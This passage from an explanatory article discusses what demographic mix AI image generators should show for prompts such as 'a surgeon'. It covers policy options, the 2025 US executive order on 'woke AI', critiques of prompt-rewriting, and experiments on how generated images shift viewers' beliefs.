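**Equal shares** for every group are perhaps the most intuitive target, according to AlDahoul and colleagues. This target requires no labor statistics, is easy to check, and doesn't treat past discrimination as a standard to copy. With two gender categories, each gets 50%. For race, the shares depend on how the developer divides people up. The face dataset that AlDahoul and colleagues used has seven groups, including East Asian and Southeast Asian, which would together make up 29% of the surgeons. The researchers merged those two groups, which reduces their combined share to 17% under the same rule. Equal shares can also make a profession look much more integrated than it is.

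OpenAI said it used the mix of **the world's population** for DALL-E 2, which makes some sense for a product with users in most countries. About 59% of the world's people live in Asia, 19% in Africa and 9% in Europe, so most generated surgeons would look Asian. But hardly anyone lives in a place with that mix. When OpenAI released DALL-E 3, it acknowledged that its default might not match the population of "every, or even any, specific culture or geographic region".

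Developers could base the mix of people on the user's own country. A hospital in Lagos that needs a picture of a surgeon for a poster probably wants one who could work there, and this approach would often produce one. It would fail when the picture is about somewhere else, such as when a teacher in Oslo prepares a lesson on hospitals in Kenya. Members of minorities would rarely see people like themselves unless they asked. The developer would still have to decide whether to match the country's population or its surgeons, which in England means choosing between 50% and 15% women.

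**Historical accuracy** applies only when the prompt specifies a time or an event. If someone asks for a surgeon in London in 1900, a man is the reasonable default. Following history avoids the mistakes that embarrassed Google, and Wan and colleagues showed that a rewriter can look up the relevant facts. But historical records describe what was usual, and some women practiced surgery in London in 1900. Users may also want to depart from history, as the musical *Hamilton* does by casting non-white actors as the Founding Fathers. An explicit request should therefore override the historical default.

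Developers can have the system ask the user who should appear, since only the user knows whether the picture is for a recruitment poster, a history book or a joke. The company then doesn't have to choose for everyone. But few people want to answer questions about race and gender every time they request a picture. If someone requests a surgeon, a less intrusive option is to show several surgeons who differ in race and gender and let the user pick one.

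Even then, the options influence the choice. *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content* (Gao, Xia and Zhong, 2025) reports five preregistered experiments with 2,994 American adults. People were more likely to choose a stereotypical picture when the set contained more of them. A company that offers four male surgeons and one female surgeon therefore makes users more likely to choose a man. Making people aware of the stereotypes could lead them to avoid harmful ones, but it didn't stop them from choosing those they considered harmless.

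Some of these positions are compatible. A generator can follow explicit requests first, then any historical or local setting in the prompt, and use a general target only when neither applies. That would have prevented the worst Gemini pictures, whichever general target Google had preferred. It doesn't settle how to handle a request for just "a surgeon". People disagree about whether that picture should reflect the profession as it is or show who could belong to it, and more accurate measurements can't resolve that disagreement.

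### A political answer

In July 2025, US President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It gives the example of an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" includes historical accuracy, and "ideological neutrality" rules out manipulating answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

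The order makes an exception for judgments that the user asks for or can readily see. A hidden instruction to diversify pictures would therefore be hard to reconcile with the order, but a published instruction or a setting the user controls would be more likely to comply. The order's definition of a language model refers to answers in natural language, so it may not cover an image generator sold on its own. It more clearly covers a chat model that rewrites prompts.

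The Office of Management and Budget issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procurement policies. The rules apply only to federal purchases, so a company can legally offer other customers a different version, though maintaining two costs money.

The order doesn't specify how many surgeons should be women. A developer who took its emphasis on accuracy to favor workforce statistics would still have to choose a country, a specialty and a year. Leaving the model alone isn't simply neutral either, since its default can change with the wording of the prompt.

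### Different faces in the same scene

Other critics object that diversity instructions change too little. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford told New Scientist that OpenAI's additions to DALL-E 2 prompts were "a sticking plaster". In her view, they made the output seem less biased without changing the culture that had produced the training data. *How ChatGPT learned to mask its image bias without fixing it*, a Mind the Product article based on one writer's own tests, similarly argues that asking ChatGPT to be unbiased leads to surface-level changes.

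AlDahoul and colleagues found evidence for a version of this argument. They used SDXL to generate 1,000 pictures of people from each of six racial groups and measured how closely the faces within each group resembled one another. The faces of White people varied the most and those of Middle Eastern people the least. In a small sample examined by eye, the Middle Eastern men were all bearded and brown-skinned, and the women all seemed to be wearing traditional clothes. If a rewriter added "Middle Eastern" to one-sixth of the prompts, the group would get an equal share of the pictures, but the pictures would still repeat a stereotype.

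This problem is partly fixable. When the researchers trained SDXL further on varied photographs from Flickr, the average similarity between Middle Eastern faces fell from 0.61 to 0.41, where 1 means identical. A figure for photographs of real people would make the comparison more informative, since real people also resemble one another to some degree.

Varying people's appearance also leaves their roles unchanged. If a rewriter varied the volunteer's race in "volunteer helps children in Africa", the picture would still show an outsider helping needy African children. Alenichev objects mainly to who helps and who receives help in such images, so a Korean or Brazilian volunteer would address only part of the objection. A rewriter could make the volunteer a local nurse and the children well dressed, but it would then be making many decisions the user hadn't asked for. Developers could reasonably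 reply to Wachter that they can't repair the surrounding culture but can at least control what their products show. The value of that control depends partly on whether the pictures affect anyone.

### Do the pictures change what people think?

In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with ordinary search results. They recruited a nationally representative sample of 450 Americans, of whom 423 finished. One group looked up 22 occupations on Google Images and uploaded a picture of each, while another looked them up on Google News and uploaded a written description of each. A control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. Everyone then rated which gender they associated with each occupation, on a scale from −1 (women) to 1 (men).

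The researchers compared the strength of these associations, ignoring their direction, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (the strongest possible). The image group's ratings were 0.06 stronger than those of the text and control groups, which hardly differed from each other. The difference was much larger for some occupations, such as "model", whose average rating was −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the image group.

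An effect of 0.06 is modest. The uploaded pictures were 0.42 more gendered than the uploaded texts, so participants' beliefs differed by only about a seventh as much as the material they had found. But participants spent only one session on the task, and people see pictures of occupations all the time.

They also took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure how readily people link men with science and women with the liberal arts. The image group scored 0.11 higher than the control group. Its score differed from the text group's by 0.05, which could be due to chance. Three days later, the image group was still the only one that differed significantly from the control group. Psychologists disagree about how reliable this kind of test is, and Guilbeault and colleagues treat the result as only suggestive.

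The random assignment makes this good evidence that searching for pictures strengthens gender associations more than searching for text. It is weaker evidence about the mix of people in the pictures, because nobody saw a deliberately balanced set and participants' existing beliefs may have affected which pictures they chose to upload. In their 2025 study of age, Guilbeault and colleagues found that searching for pictures of occupations also strengthened age-related gender bias in 459 participants' beliefs and hiring preferences.

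In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked Stable Diffusion for pictures of financial managers, and 85% of the pictures showed white men. In an experiment, 100 participants looked at six faces, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They then saw the generated managers, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and repeated the task.

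| Group | Chose a white man before | Chose a white man after |
|---|---|---|
| Saw Stable Diffusion's managers | 32.4% | 38.2% |
| Saw abstract patterns | 28.4% | 27.3% |

The two changes differ by about seven percentage points, which is usually considered a small to medium effect (Cohen's d = 0.46). Glickman and Sharot report that a follow-up experiment replicated the finding. The test covered one occupation and measured the effect right after participants viewed the pictures. Participants also knew that the pictures were supposed to show financial managers, so some may have used them as hints about the expected answer.

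AlDahoul and colleagues compared stereotyped pictures with varied ones, which neither of these experiments did. In one of their preregistered studies, participants saw six pictures of accountants, mathematicians or tailors. Either all six showed men, as SDXL's pictures of these professions tend to, or half showed women. Participants then estimated the percentage of men in that profession in the United States. Those who saw only men gave more biased estimates than people who saw no pictures, and those who saw the mixed set gave less biased ones. Telling participants that an artist had made the pictures, instead of AI, made no significant difference.

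A similar study about race, using chefs, dietitians and journalists, gave a partly different result. The varied pictures reduced bias, but six white faces didn't significantly increase it. Less "bias" here means a lower estimate of the share of white people, which isn't always more accurate. The varied set showed one white person out of six, and anyone who took that literally would guess that 17% of American chefs are white, which is far too low. The experiment shows that a mix of faces can shift people's idea of a profession toward that mix.

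Both sides of the argument about targets can use this finding. If pictures influence beliefs, a generator that shows only male surgeons may strengthen a stereotype, and one that shows half of them as women may lead people to overestimate how many surgeons are women. The experiments alone don't support either target. They also measured beliefs within days at most, so it is hard to say whether such small changes fade or build up over years of seeing generated pictures.

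Viewers may not notice the skew themselves. Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Algorithmic bias in image-generating artificial intelligence*, showed pictures to 495 people and told some of them that the pictures were made by AI. People who were told this judged pictures of college students to be less biased. For pictures of older people, it made no such difference, but participants reported more moral outrage if they thought AI was responsible. Labeling pictures as AI-generated therefore doesn't reliably put viewers on guard, and it may make them less critical of some pictures.
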